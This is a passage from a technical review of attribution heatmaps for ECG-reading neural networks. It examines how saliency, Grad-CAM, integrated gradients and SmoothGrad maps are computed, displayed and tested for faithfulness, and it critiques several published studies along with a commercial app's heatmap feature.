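Suh and colleagues rated Grad-CAM the best of eleven methods, but that result may not carry over to twelve-lead ECGs. They used single-lead recordings, and two of their three measures tested whether the map picked out the abnormal beat, which a coarse map can do. Wagner and colleagues tested whether maps picked out the right lead and the right wave in twelve-lead ECGs, and they preferred plain saliency.

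Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, point by point. The product gives each lead its own scores, at the time resolution of the input. But all of the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which discards negative evidence.

### Intervals and rhythm

All these methods score points or stretches of the recording, but many ECG diagnoses depend on the distance between points. In first-degree heart block, for example, the P wave and the QRS complex can both have a normal height and shape, with only the interval between them too long. A map for a network that measures this interval would probably highlight the edges of both waves, but a map for a network that uses the height of the P wave and takes the QRS complex as a landmark might highlight the same edges.

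A little calculus shows why gradients miss the interval. Moving a wave later by a short time δ changes the voltage at each point by about −δ times the slope of the tracing there, written *x*′(t) in this formula. The network's score therefore changes by about

$$\Delta s\approx-\delta\sum_t\frac{\partial s}{\partial x(t)}\,x'(t)$$

where the sum covers the samples of the wave. Many small gradients can add up to a large effect, though none of them stands out on the map. The signs matter as well, and a saliency map has thrown them away. One could compute this sum and report how sensitive the network is to the position of the P wave, but that would be a different explanation from a heatmap.

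Attribution methods do worse when a prediction depends on rhythm. The irregular gaps between beats in atrial fibrillation are mostly flat line, which scores about zero under gradient × input and under integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Covering a flat stretch with zeros also changes nothing. Covering an R peak does change the rhythm, because it creates a pause, so occlusion can highlight the peaks, but it would also highlight them for a network that used only their height. Beck and John point out that shuffling samples, as some methods do, destroys the time order on which the prediction may depend. Premature atrial beats are abnormal mainly because they come early. For these beats, their GradientSHAP map sometimes, but not consistently, highlighted the tail of the previous heartbeat, which is a plausible clue to timing for a network given only one beat.

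QRS width raises the same difficulty. Wagner and colleagues could not establish from the attribution maps that their networks used QRS width to recognise left bundle branch block. They found this with a separate test based on example ECGs.

Some methods score pairs of inputs. Integrated Hessians, which Wang and colleagues describe, applies integrated gradients twice to measure how the effect of one input depends on another. An input of only 3,000 voltages has about 4.5 million pairs, too many to overlay on a tracing.

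## From attribution scores to the picture on the screen

An attribution method produces a grid of scores, which software turns into a heatmap in several steps. The software may drop the scores' signs, smooth the scores or average them over time. It then scales them, often hides the lowest, and colours the rest. Different choices at these steps can produce very different pictures from the same scores.

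ECG-SMART-NET is a useful example because its developers describe most of their choices. The network is designed to detect occlusion myocardial infarction, a heart attack in which one or more coronary arteries are completely blocked. *ECG-SMART-NET* (Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that about two thirds of these infarctions are hard to see on a twelve-lead ECG. The developers trained and tested the network on 10,893 ECGs from patients with chest pain, using median beats trimmed to 800 ms. The network analyses each lead separately and combines the leads only in its last convolutional layer, so it can still assign scores to individual leads. The maps come from the best of ten trained versions, which had an AUROC of 0.93 on its test set.

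### Keeping or dropping the sign

Riek and colleagues computed saliency maps in the strict sense, which drop the signs of the gradients. The colour at a point therefore doesn't show whether a higher voltage there would raise or lower the score.

A map that keeps the sign of the scores may still not show what counts for or against the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has 1 mm of ST depression and the gradient there is −0.2 per millimetre, meaning that raising the voltage would lower the score. Gradient × input is then (−0.2) × (−1) = +0.2, which is positive because the depression supports the diagnosis when compared with a flat line. The same ST segment would be one colour on a map of signed gradients and the opposite colour on a map of gradient × input.

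The meaning of a negative score also depends on the model's outputs. *ECG-IMN* (2026), which describes a network that calculates signed contributions directly, distinguishes two cases. If a single output decides between infarction and normal, evidence against infarction is evidence for a normal ECG. If each diagnosis has its own output, a negative score is evidence only against that diagnosis.

Positive and negative scores can cancel when software adds them. A network that reads the ECG as a colour picture has three scores for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Riek and colleagues computed their gradients with Captum, a toolkit from Meta. Captum's image-plotting function adds the three scores and then, by default, takes the absolute value of the sum. An example in *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the toolkit Zennit, takes the absolute values before adding them. For scores of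 +3, −3 and 0, Captum's function gives 0 and the Zennit example gives 6.

### Smoothing and averaging

Riek and colleagues averaged the scores over 40 ms windows, the width of one small square on ECG paper. At 500 samples a second, each window contains 20 samples, so 240 coloured cells replace 4,800 scores. This makes the map much easier to read, but it favours broad features over narrow ones. Suppose one sample at the edge of a Q wave scores 1 and the other 19 in its window score 0, giving an average of 0.05. A stretch of ST segment with a steady score of 0.2 would then look four times as important, although its highest score is a fifth of the Q wave's.

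Other software blurs the scores instead. The default settings in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* include a Gaussian blur with a radius of 5, to draw attention to regions rather than single pixels. This is reasonable for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. On a grid with one row per lead, the same blur would also spread scores between leads in adjacent rows, as aVF and V1 usually are. A blur for ECGs should run along the time axis only, and its width should be set in milliseconds, because five samples last 10 ms at 500 samples a second but 50 ms at 100.

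### Scaling

Software commonly scales each map to its own maximum, so the highest score always gets the strongest colour. If two ECGs have the same pattern of scores, but one peaks at 0.9 and the other at 0.009, both peaks become 1 after scaling and the heatmaps are identical. The viewer can't tell that the model was a hundred times more sensitive to the first recording than to the second.

Roughly speaking, Captum's plotting function gives full colour to the largest scores, those that together make up 2% of the total, and scales the others relative to the smallest score in that group. It produces a warning only if this scaling value is below 0.00001, so the ECG with a peak of 0.009 would normally not trigger one. The function leaves out the colour bar by default, but adding one would not help here because it would run from 0 to 1 for both ECGs.

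The problem affects published comparisons too. *Deep learning augmented ECG analysis to identify biomarker-defined myocardial injury* describes maps for three positive examples and one negative example, each scaled separately from 0 to 1, so the strength of the colours cannot show whether the network responded more to the positive examples. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares maps on twelve-lead ECGs with maps on a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's electrical activity, and uses one scale for all its figures. This makes the maps easier to compare, though weak ones will look pale.

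Scaling each lead separately hides differences between leads. Suppose lead V3 has 60% of the total score and lead aVR has 2% (invented figures). If the software scales each lead to its own maximum, both leads get a patch of the darkest red, and aVR looks as important as V3. Reporting each lead's share as a number solves this problem. Riek and colleagues calculated the share by adding up the scores in a lead and dividing by the total for all twelve leads. Equal shares would be 8.3% each. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* similarly summarises its saliency maps with an importance index for every lead and class. (In Wolff-Parkinson-White, an extra pathway connects the atria and ventricles.)

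Even these shares depend on the units of the input. Riek and colleagues standardised the voltages within each lead, so each gradient is measured per standard deviation rather than per millivolt. If the standard deviation is 0.1 millivolts in one lead and 0.4 in another, and the model is equally sensitive to a one-millivolt change in either, the second lead scores about four times as high.

Signed scores need a colour scale with zero in the middle. Zennit's guide illustrates this with values from −0.5 to 1 and a scale that runs from blue through white to red. If the software maps the lowest value to blue and the highest to red, 0.25 appears white and zero appears pale blue. On an ECG, the flat stretches between waves often score close to zero, so they would look like weak evidence against the diagnosis. A symmetric scale from −1 to 1 makes zero white.

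### Thresholds, colours and beats

Many displays hide scores below a threshold to reduce clutter. In an example from the CineECG study, clinically relevant segments at around 325 ms stayed below the threshold in almost every lead. The study attributes this to a bias of gradient methods towards tall, rapidly changing deflections over sustained changes in voltage. If the threshold is a percentile, the display also highlights something on every recording, even when every score is negligible.

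The colour scale can also act as a threshold. In one example from Captum's *TorchVision Interpret*, a tutorial that uses photographs, the scale goes from white to black over the first quarter of its range and stays black above that, so a score of 0.25 looks the same as a score of 1.

The colours have no agreed meaning either. Captum's default scale for signed scores uses green for positive and red for negative, while Zennit's uses red for positive and blue for negative. ECG-SMART-NET's maps use dark red for high importance of either sign and bright yellow for low importance. A clinician used to one of these displays could read another backwards.

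Recolouring an ECG might change the attribution scores if the network takes the ECG as an image, whereas recolouring the heatmap only changes how the scores are displayed. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) points out that colouring the tracing adds no information. The colours can still change how a network first trained on photographs processes the tracing, and the attribution method has to explain that processing.

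The last choice is how much of the recording to show. If a model takes the full ten seconds, every beat has its own scores, and a display can show them all or average them into one beat. Averaging brings out recurring patterns but dilutes rare ones. If one premature beat in ten scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the average is 0.1. If a model takes a median beat, there are scores for only that beat, and software has to repeat them to colour the full tracing. This would be misleading for ECG-SMART-NET because its preprocessing removes ectopic beats, those that start outside the heart's normal pacemaker, before it calculates the median, so any colour on an ectopic beat would refer to voltages that the network never received.

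### What stood out in the ECG-SMART-NET maps

Riek and colleagues made a map for each of the 83 test-set ECGs with an occlusion infarction, scaled each lead separately, and averaged the maps into one. In most leads, the darkest regions were the ST segment and the T wave. Leads aVL and I contributed most often.

Cardiologists look for signs of a blocked artery in the ST segment and T wave, so the map is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. At a normal heart rate, the ST segment and T wave fill more than a third of the trimmed beat, which runs from 300 ms before the R peak to 500 ms after it. The 40 ms averaging also favours broad features like these. A matching map of patients without an occlusion would have helped show whether the same regions are dark there too. At its chosen cut-off, the model detected 62 of the 83 infarctions (74.7%), so the average also includes 21 that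 it missed.

The leads have to be ranked by their calculated shares, because scaling each lead separately removes the differences in size between them. If each lead's maximum is set to 1, as is usual, how dark a lead looks in the aggregate map depends largely on how consistently it peaks at the same moment. A lead with 2% of the total that always peaks in the same window would average 1 there. A lead with 60% that is equally likely to peak in any of four windows could average as little as 0.25 in each and look much paler.

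Riek and colleagues suggest that aVL and I may have stood out because of which arteries were blocked in these patients, and they call for further investigation. Another type of model gives some support for aVL. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that members of the same group built from measured ECG features. Its most important features were the ST amplitude in lead III, the ST amplitude in aVL and the T-wave amplitude in aVL, and none of the top five was specific to lead I. The review notes that aVL changes early when the artery supplying the inferior wall is blocked. But an average is a poor guide to any one patient, and Riek and colleagues stress that individual maps highlight different leads. *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial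 infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians who rated such maps noticed that leads I and aVL were often emphasised even when other leads had obvious ST changes.

### A commercial display

PMcardio is an app that interprets ECGs from a photograph or a digital file, and doctors use it to look for the same kind of infarction. The only detailed description of its heatmap feature, ECGxplain, seems to be the maker's own, in Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025). The model works on 2.5-second segments of the ECG. The display gives each lead an influence score, which the software calculates by removing the lead and measuring the effect on the prediction. It also shades the background of the tracing blue, darker for the more important segments.

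The lead scores are easy to understand, but like other forms of occlusion, they can miss leads that carry the same information as each other. In an inferior infarction, leads II, III and aVF might all score low even though the model relied on them heavily. Powerful Medical tells users that a lead without a score had little or no effect, which would be wrong in this case.

The company does not explain what replaces a removed lead, how the software calculates the blue shading, whether it scales the shading separately for each ECG, or whether blue can mark evidence against an infarction. One caption mentions a heatmap for every positive case, and another mentions one for every case. If only positive results come with a heatmap, a doctor can't use one to examine a negative result that may be a missed infarction.

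Powerful Medical's product page describes ECGxplain as "helping clinicians interpret results with confidence". The company's post on the feature lists results from a hospital in Belgium, including a 68% reduction in false positive alerts, but these are for PMcardio as a whole, not the heatmap. Other researchers have studied PMcardio's diagnoses. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared the accuracy of its infarction model with that of emergency physicians and two general-purpose language models on 36 ECGs. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) evaluates the model in a Portuguese cohort. There appears to be no published independent test of ECGxplain, so its effect on doctors' decisions is unknown.

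### What a display should state

A heatmap should come with a note of the attribution method and any baseline it uses, how the software scaled the scores, and whether colour marks evidence for the diagnosis, evidence against it, or only sensitivity. For a single ECG-SMART-NET map with each lead scaled separately, a caption could read: "Colour shows absolute gradients, averaged over 40 ms. Each lead has its own scale, so colours are not comparable between leads. Colour does not show whether a segment counts for or against an infarction."

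A doctor treating a patient with chest pain may not have time to read a caption, so the most important information should be in the picture. It should show each lead's share next to the lead's name, use separate colours for evidence for and against if the method can tell them apart, and keep the same colour scale for every patient. The developer could set that scale from a large reference set of ECGs, and a recording with a peak score of 0.009 would then look almost blank.

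## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Developers can check an AI-ECG model's output against a diagnosis, but they have no similar reference for its heatmap. Researchers therefore test whether the map behaves as they would expect a faithful one to. If the network has found an abnormal beat, the map should highlight that beat. Altering the highlighted points should change the output, and replacing the network's weights should change the map. However, a faithful map can fail some of these tests, and a worthless one can pass others.

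### Colouring the abnormal beat

Localisation tests compare a map with a region that people have marked in advance. Suh and colleagues took their regions from Icentia11K, a public collection of single-lead recordings in which every beat has a label. They trained a network to sort eight-second ECG segments into three classes: only normal beats, at least one premature beat from the atria, or at least one from the ventricles. When the network classifies a segment as containing a premature beat, the map should highlight that beat.

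Their localisation score measures how far two sets of samples overlap. If the premature beats contain *n* samples (set *B*), the other set *A* consists of the *n* samples with the highest attribution scores, and

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a recording has 1,000 samples, 200 of them in premature beats, and 120 of the 200 highest-scoring samples fall in those beats. Together the two sets cover 200 + 200 − 120 = 280 samples, so the overlap is the 120 shared samples divided by 280, or 0.43. Random scores would put about 40 of the top 200 in the premature beats, for an overlap of 40/360 = 0.11. Random maps of the real recordings also had an overlap of 0.11.

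The pointing game uses only the position with the highest score and counts a hit if that position falls in a premature beat. Random maps got a hit 19% of the time.

Grad-CAM scored highest of the eleven methods on both measures, with an overlap of 0.48 and a hit rate of 70% in the pointing game. Integrated gradients had a similar hit rate, 68%, but an overlap of only 0.22.

Much of that gap may come from the width of the coloured areas. If the network in the 1,000-sample example used only 50 samples around the QRS complex of a premature beat, a perfect map would give those 50 the highest scores and rank the other 950 in no particular order. Its top 200 would then include about 74 samples from premature beats, for an overlap of only 0.23, although it would win the pointing game every time. Grad-CAM's scores change slowly along the recording, so its highest scores tend to fill whole beats,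 which raises the overlap score whether or not the network used the whole beat.

The marked region can also be the wrong standard for judging a heatmap. A network can only identify a beat as premature by locating the beat before it, so a map that highlights the earlier R peak might be faithful, but it would count as a miss if only the premature beat were marked.

Suh and colleagues tested only recordings that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 90%, so that the network's mistakes would not lower the maps' scores. This is sensible for comparing methods, but the scores don't cover maps of wrong predictions, which are the ones a doctor most needs to recognise.

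### Altering the points that matter most

Perturbation tests don't need a marked region. A deletion test alters the recording's points in order, from highest-scoring to lowest, and records the model's output along the way. If the model's confidence starts at 1 and falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 after the test has altered 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recording, the area under the curve is 0.2. A small area is good because it means the confidence fell early. An insertion test starts from a blank or fully altered recording and restores the highest-scoring points first, so a large area is good.

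The degradation score that Suh and colleagues used is the difference between the areas under two deletion curves. For the second curve, the lowest-scoring points are altered first. In the example, if the model's confidence then runs 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the area is 0.8. Subtracting the first curve's area of 0.2 gives a degradation score of 0.6. Random maps give much the same curve in both directions, so they score about zero.

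For this test, Suh and colleagues replaced windows of 16 samples (64 ms) with their own mean. Grad-CAM again scored highest at 0.888, but integrated gradients (0.885) and DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and gradient × input (all above 0.87) nearly tied with it. Grad-CAM's clear win in the study therefore depends on the overlap score, which favours broad maps. Plain saliency scored far lower, at 0.346.

Guided backpropagation had the same results as saliency on all three measures, to four decimal places. The two methods use different rules, so three such matches are very unlikely. The software may have calculated the plain gradient both times. If so, the study did not test guided backpropagation, and its result for Guided Grad-CAM, which uses guided backpropagation, is also doubtful.

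All perturbation tests share the weakness of occlusion: the output may fall because the altered ECG is unlike the recordings the network was trained on. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists one possible remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the top-ranked points from the data, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on altered recordings, the ones it is tested on resemble its training data.

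But the new network can learn to use other information. Suppose the original network detected left bundle branch block from the wide QRS complex in lead V1, and a faithful map highlighted that complex. A network trained without that part of V1 could use the wide QRS complex in V6 instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the faithful map would look like a poor one. The leads of an ECG repeat a lot of information, so ROAR is better at showing which information is irreplaceable than at showing what a particular network used.

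### Twelve methods and ninety models

Arends and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests, using 873,710 median-beat ECGs from 192,257 patients at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, which gave 90 models. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied twelve attribution methods to a test set of 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients, producing over 1.5 million maps. The test set was small because producing a map takes far more computation than making a prediction.

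In their first experiment, Arends and colleagues measured how closely different methods agree about the same model and the same ECG. They smoothed each map slightly and calculated the correlation between maps, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients agreed almost perfectly (0.96), as expected, because they calculate nearly the same quantity. Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of 0.37 with guided backpropagation, one of the two methods it combines. Correlations between methods from different families were consistently low. They treat these figures as a description of the methods rather than a test of their faithfulness.

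The second experiment compared maps of the same ECG from models that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, the average correlation between maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for, which is about two thirds for SmoothGrad and 8% for Guided Grad-CAM. A doctor who saw Guided Grad-CAM maps from two equally accurate models would usually not guess that they explained the same diagnosis.

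In their third experiment, the randomisation test, Arends and colleagues randomised the layers of one atrial fibrillation model from the output back to the input. For all twelve methods, the correlation with the original maps fell within the first three steps. It fell at the same rate as the model's AUROC, except for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, where it fell more slowly and never quite disappeared.

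In the last experiment, they altered the top-ranked 1% of the input, measured the AUROC, and repeated this with each next 1% until they had altered 30%. SmoothGrad's ranking lowered the AUROC the most, to about 0.50, which is chance. The rankings from DeepLiftSHAP (the earlier DeepSHAP), gradient × input and saliency lowered it to about 0.65, and those from most other methods to about 0.75. With Grad-CAM's ranking, the AUROC was still 0.92.

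Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are too unreliable for high-stakes use and that researchers should treat them as exploratory tools. Their results support caution, but they differ between experiments. SmoothGrad performed best in two experiments but was one of the three methods that failed the randomisation test.

### How SmoothGrad can win two tests and fail a third

A method can produce consistent heatmaps across retrained models without being faithful to them. A program that ignored the network and coloured the steepest parts of the tracing would produce the same map for all ten models, giving a correlation of 1. It would fail the randomisation test, because its maps would not change. SmoothGrad is much better than that, but if part of its map comes from the ECG and the network's layout rather than from training, that part will be the same in every retrained model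 and will inflate its correlation of 0.82.

Dropping the signs of the gradients could produce such a shared part. Suppose two unrelated networks both have gradients that are small before the QRS complex and large within it, with signs that vary at random. Maps that keep the signs would have a correlation near zero. Saliency maps drop the signs, so both would be pale before the QRS complex and dark within it, and they would correlate well. This can't be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation also kept some correlation and does not require dropping the signs.

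The randomisation test can detect a map that depends too little on the learned weights, but passing it doesn't show that a map depends on them in the right way. A map of fresh random numbers would pass, since it has no correlation with any earlier map. Guided Grad-CAM also passed, although its maps were the least consistent of any method's.

The way Arends and colleagues altered the ECG probably helped SmoothGrad win the perturbation test, which makes the win less impressive than it first appears. They replaced each chosen point with a value interpolated from its neighbours and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They did this to keep the alteration itself from adding information the network could use, which can happen when a tester overwrites points with a fixed value.

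If the chosen points are scattered, interpolation barely changes the ECG. An R wave might be 1.5 millivolts high, rising and falling in straight lines over 40 ms each way. At 500 samples a second, replacing the peak sample with the average of its two neighbours lowers it by only 5%, to 1.425 millivolts. Most of the distortion comes from the noise. The article doesn't give the unit of the 0.25, but if it is millivolts, the noise is larger than many P waves.

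A short calculation shows which points are the most sensitive to noise. If the test adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to a set *S* of points, and the noise is small, the variance of the network's score *s* is about

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta s)\approx\sigma^2\sum_{i\in S}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

For a given number of points, this is largest when *S* contains the points with the largest gradients, which are the points a saliency map ranks first. When the noise is not small, the average gradient over noisy copies of the ECG, which SmoothGrad calculates, is a better guide than the gradient at the original ECG. So one would expect SmoothGrad to come first and saliency to do well, which is what happened.

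(A figure caption in the article describes the noise as multiplied rather than added. In that case the damage at each point would depend on the voltage times the gradient, and the test would favour gradient × input, which also did well.)

SmoothGrad's result is still informative because its map did find points where noise harms the model. A developer who worries about muscle noise or a loose electrode might want to know where those points are. But a clinician usually wants to know which parts of the ECG led to the diagnosis, and the test is biased for answering that question.

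Grad-CAM had the opposite problem. It normally gives all the leads the same scores, so adding noise to its top 30% corrupts a few continuous stretches of the beat in all eight leads and leaves the other 70% of the beat clean, whereas a scattered map spreads noise over every wave. The network may do better with some waves intact and others missing than with all of them noisy, even if Grad-CAM found important stretches. A fairer test would alter blocks of equal width for every method and compare the methods with two other rankings, one random and one based on the height of the tracing. Arends and colleagues report no result for random points, so it's hard to judge how bad an AUROC of 0.92 is, or how good 0.75 is.

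### Networks that measure a wave

Wagner and colleagues tested heatmaps on networks that measure the height of a wave, because they had a good idea of what a correct map should highlight. Each network gives one height per lead, so a map for the P wave in V1 should highlight the P wave in V1. They compared saliency, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM on a small network and a larger residual network for each of the P, R and T waves, six experiments in all.

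To measure whether a map picks out the right lead, they calculated what they call spatial specificity. For a target lead ℓ,

$$s_\ell=\frac{\lVert a_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12}\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

where ‖*a*ᵢ‖ is the overall size of the scores in lead *i*, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. If only the target lead had any colour, the result would be 1, and if all twelve had the same amount it would be 0.083. LRP and integrated gradients were the most specific in the chest leads. Saliency was the most specific in the limb leads, and its results varied less from one ECG to another. All the methods found the right lead more easily among the chest leads, especially V1 to V3, than among the limb leads, which is no surprise when two limb leads determine the other four.

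To pass Wagner and colleagues' timing test, a method had to give its highest scores around the wave that the network was measuring. Only saliency passed in all six experiments, and they used it for the rest of their study. The other three methods tended to score the R peak highest. According to a caption in the same paper, however, all four methods gave more relevance to the QRS complex than to the wave being measured, so saliency may have passed only narrowly.

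This is good evidence about what saliency measures, but weaker evidence that saliency is the most faithful method. If the baseline is a flat line, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient at each point by the voltage there. If the average gradient is 1 per millimetre at the top of a 1.5 mm P wave and 0.1 per millimetre at a 15 mm R peak, both points score 1.5. So a slight dependence on the R peak, perhaps as a landmark, is enough to make the map look wrong. In this experiment, the researchers knew what quantity the network was estimating, but not how.

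In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues compared nine methods on a network that estimates ECG intervals and amplitudes. Medical experts judged the heatmaps by eye, and the researchers ran a perturbation test. Some methods were clearly inferior, but the best one depended on what the network was measuring.

The experts and the perturbation test often disagreed, which is worrying because these were tasks where an expert knows exactly where to look. A map for the QT interval, for example, looks right if it highlights the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. If expert approval is a poor guide to the perturbation results even for these tasks, it is unlikely to be a better one for a diagnosis with no agreed location. Storås and colleagues recommend trying several methods to find the most suitable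 one for the task. But a developer who tries nine methods and keeps the map that cardiologists like best has chosen it because it looks plausible, so the choice should also depend on a test of whether the map reflects the model.

### Why Grad-CAM came first in one study and last in another

Grad-CAM and saliency have had very different results in these studies.

| | Suh and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues | Arends and colleagues |
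|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One lead, 8 seconds | Twelve leads, 2.5 seconds | Eight leads, one median beat |
| Network's task | Find premature beats | Measure the height of a wave | Detect one of nine diagnoses |
| What the test required | Find the right beat; alter 64 ms windows | Find the right lead and wave | Alter single points |
| Grad-CAM | Best of 11 | Often coloured the R peak | Least damage of 12 methods |
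| Saliency | Far behind the leaders | Best of 4 | Among the four most damaging |

The number of beats in the input probably helps explain why Suh's results differ from Arends's. The type of network doesn't, because both groups used residual networks with filters seven samples wide. An eight-second recording has about ten beats, and a map only has to be accurate to within a beat to find the premature one. A median beat is a single beat, so the map has to identify the wave and the lead, and Grad-CAM is poor at both.

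The Grad-CAM maps of the Utrecht networks may also have contained very little information about time. If the networks halve the time resolution after every two of their 22 layers, exactly as described, the last layer has a single position for the whole beat, and a map from that layer can't distinguish one part of the beat from another. The article doesn't say which layer the maps came from, and an earlier one might have worked better. The choice of layer is unlikely to fully explain Grad-CAM's poor results, though, because class activation methods also often did badly in perturbation tests on xECGArch, a network designed to be interpretable, according to Arends and colleagues.

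The result also depends on how the test alters the ECG. Replacing a 64 ms window with its mean can flatten a whole narrow wave, which favours broad maps. Adding noise to single points favours gradients. Both studies call this part of the evaluation a perturbation test, but their tests measure different properties of the map. Suh and a partly different team published a longer comparison in 2024, which Arends and colleagues cite as part of the evidence that performance depends on the task and that there is no agreed way to choose a method.

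A developer therefore can't assume that the method that did best in a published comparison will suit a new model. Suh's results are a reasonable starting point for a model that searches a long single-lead recording for abnormal beats, but Wagner's tests are closer to the task of a twelve-lead model that diagnoses infarction from the shape of one beat.

### Good results for an arrhythmia model

Some studies report that their maps passed every test. Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, trained a convolutional network to classify single heartbeats from a standard arrhythmia database, then applied Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The network's accuracy was 98.5%. The area under the deletion curve was 0.21 and under the insertion curve 0.89. Removing the top-ranked 20% of points cut the model's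 confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random points. After they randomised the weights, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.18.

These are better checks than most ECG papers include, especially the random comparison. But randomly chosen points are a weak baseline, because they are scattered over the whole beat and most of them lie where little happens. The QRS complex received 61% of the maps' total score. Deleting it would presumably disturb almost any arrhythmia model, so a fixed map that always highlighted the QRS complex might have done just as well. Comparing the maps with that fixed map would have shown whether they contained anything specific to the model.

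Fatima and colleagues give one set of results for two methods without saying which method it describes. The numbers also imply an odd deletion curve. If the confidence started near 1 and never rose, the first 20% of the curve contributes at least 0.57 × 0.2 = 0.11 to the area. That leaves less than 0.10 for the other 80%, so the confidence must have averaged below 0.12 there. It could have fallen steeply just after the 20% mark, but a plot of the curve would make that easier to believe.

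The maps also leave out the intervals between R peaks, which the network receives as separate inputs alongside the waveform. The published scores for the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the baseline add up to 100%, with no share for the intervals. For a premature beat, the intervals may be the best evidence available to the network, but colouring the waveform cannot show how much it relied on them.

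Fatima and colleagues also added noise to the ECGs and found that the QRS complex's average share fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 58.9%. Salih and colleagues use the term continuity for the requirement that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. The average share is a blunt measure of continuity because it would stay the same even if the coloured point moved from one side of the QRS complex to the other in every patient.

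### Retrained models: different maps or different reasons?

Arends and colleagues treat the low agreement between retrained models' maps as a weakness of the attribution methods, on the principle that functionally equivalent models should get similar maps. That principle applies to networks that give the same output for every input. Their ten models for each diagnosis merely had similar accuracy, and models with the same AUROC can still disagree about individual patients.

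Even models that make the same prediction for every patient may use different evidence. In left bundle branch block, the QRS complex is wide in both V1 and V6. Depending on their starting weights, one network may learn to detect the block mainly from V1 and another from V6, and faithful maps of the two should then differ. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that training can lead to different but equally valid solutions. They also note that agreement was only moderate (0.57) for normal sinus rhythm, where they expected few relevant segments. But a normal rhythm can be recognized from the P wave in several leads, so even there networks could rely on different leads.

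An experiment could test whether the maps of two retrained models differ because the models differ or because the method is noisy. It would delete the top-ranked points of each map from the input of both models. If each model's performance drops more when the points from its own map are deleted than when the points from the other map are, the maps reflect real differences between the models. If deleting either map's points lowers performance equally in both models, the differences between the maps are mostly noise from the method. Arends and colleagues had 90 models, enough for this comparison, but do not report one.

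Whether retraining a model changes its heatmaps matters more for research than for patient care. A hospital uses one model at a time, and a map can be faithful to that model even if a retrained version would produce a different one. But if a researcher is looking for a new sign of disease and only one of ten equally accurate models highlights a feature, the finding may have more to do with that model's starting weights than with the heart. The obvious precaution is to average the maps of several models.

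Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) raise other objections to the Utrecht study in their letter *From signal to bedside*. The Utrecht researchers used data from one centre and networks with the same architecture, tuned the attribution methods by rule of thumb, and did not repeat the tests on outside data. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept the study's main conclusion but say the instability may partly reflect this dataset or architecture.

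Architecture seems the most serious concern. Transformers have no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, and their gradients may behave differently, so we can't assume the figures apply to them. Data from a second hospital would be less likely to change the results, since a formula such as gradient × input favours tall waves wherever the ECG comes from. The tuning also matters. Arends and colleagues adjusted each method's settings until the maps no longer changed visibly. That works for settings that only affect numerical accuracy, such as the number of steps in integrated gradients, but not for the amount of noise in SmoothGrad or the choice of baseline, because these change what the method measures.

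Another limitation is that many of the diagnoses used to train the models came from the ECG machine's own software, except where a physician had corrected them. The networks therefore learned partly to imitate a conventional program, and their maps may be more or less stable than those of a network trained on diagnoses from echocardiograms or blood tests.

### Few papers test their maps

Most papers that show ECG heatmaps don't run any of these tests. Salih and colleagues, who reviewed how cardiac studies evaluate explanations, say that evaluation is still rare and that no standard measure exists. Wagner and colleagues say that earlier ECG studies rarely justified their choice of method.

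In *ECG-XPLAIM*, Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) tested their network's performance more rigorously than its explanations. They trained the network to detect several rhythm and conduction disorders and tested it on a separate public dataset. They reported sensitivity, specificity and AUROC with confidence intervals, and used formal statistical tests to compare the network with three others. To assess interpretability, they generated Grad-CAM maps for correct and incorrect predictions and examined which parts of the waveform were highlighted. They conclude that Grad-CAM revealed the physiologically relevant segments that influenced the predictions. Inspecting the maps can support the claim that these segments are physiologically relevant, but showing that they influenced the predictions requires a test on the model.

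*Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* is another exception, besides Fatima and colleagues. It applied standard sanity checks to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and a cardiologist among its authors reviewed the results. Both analyses are in the supplement. Effort is a poor excuse for omitting such checks, because a randomisation test needs no new patients, labels or further training, only a copy of the network with randomised weights and a second set of maps.

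## Whether highlighted segments match cardiac physiology

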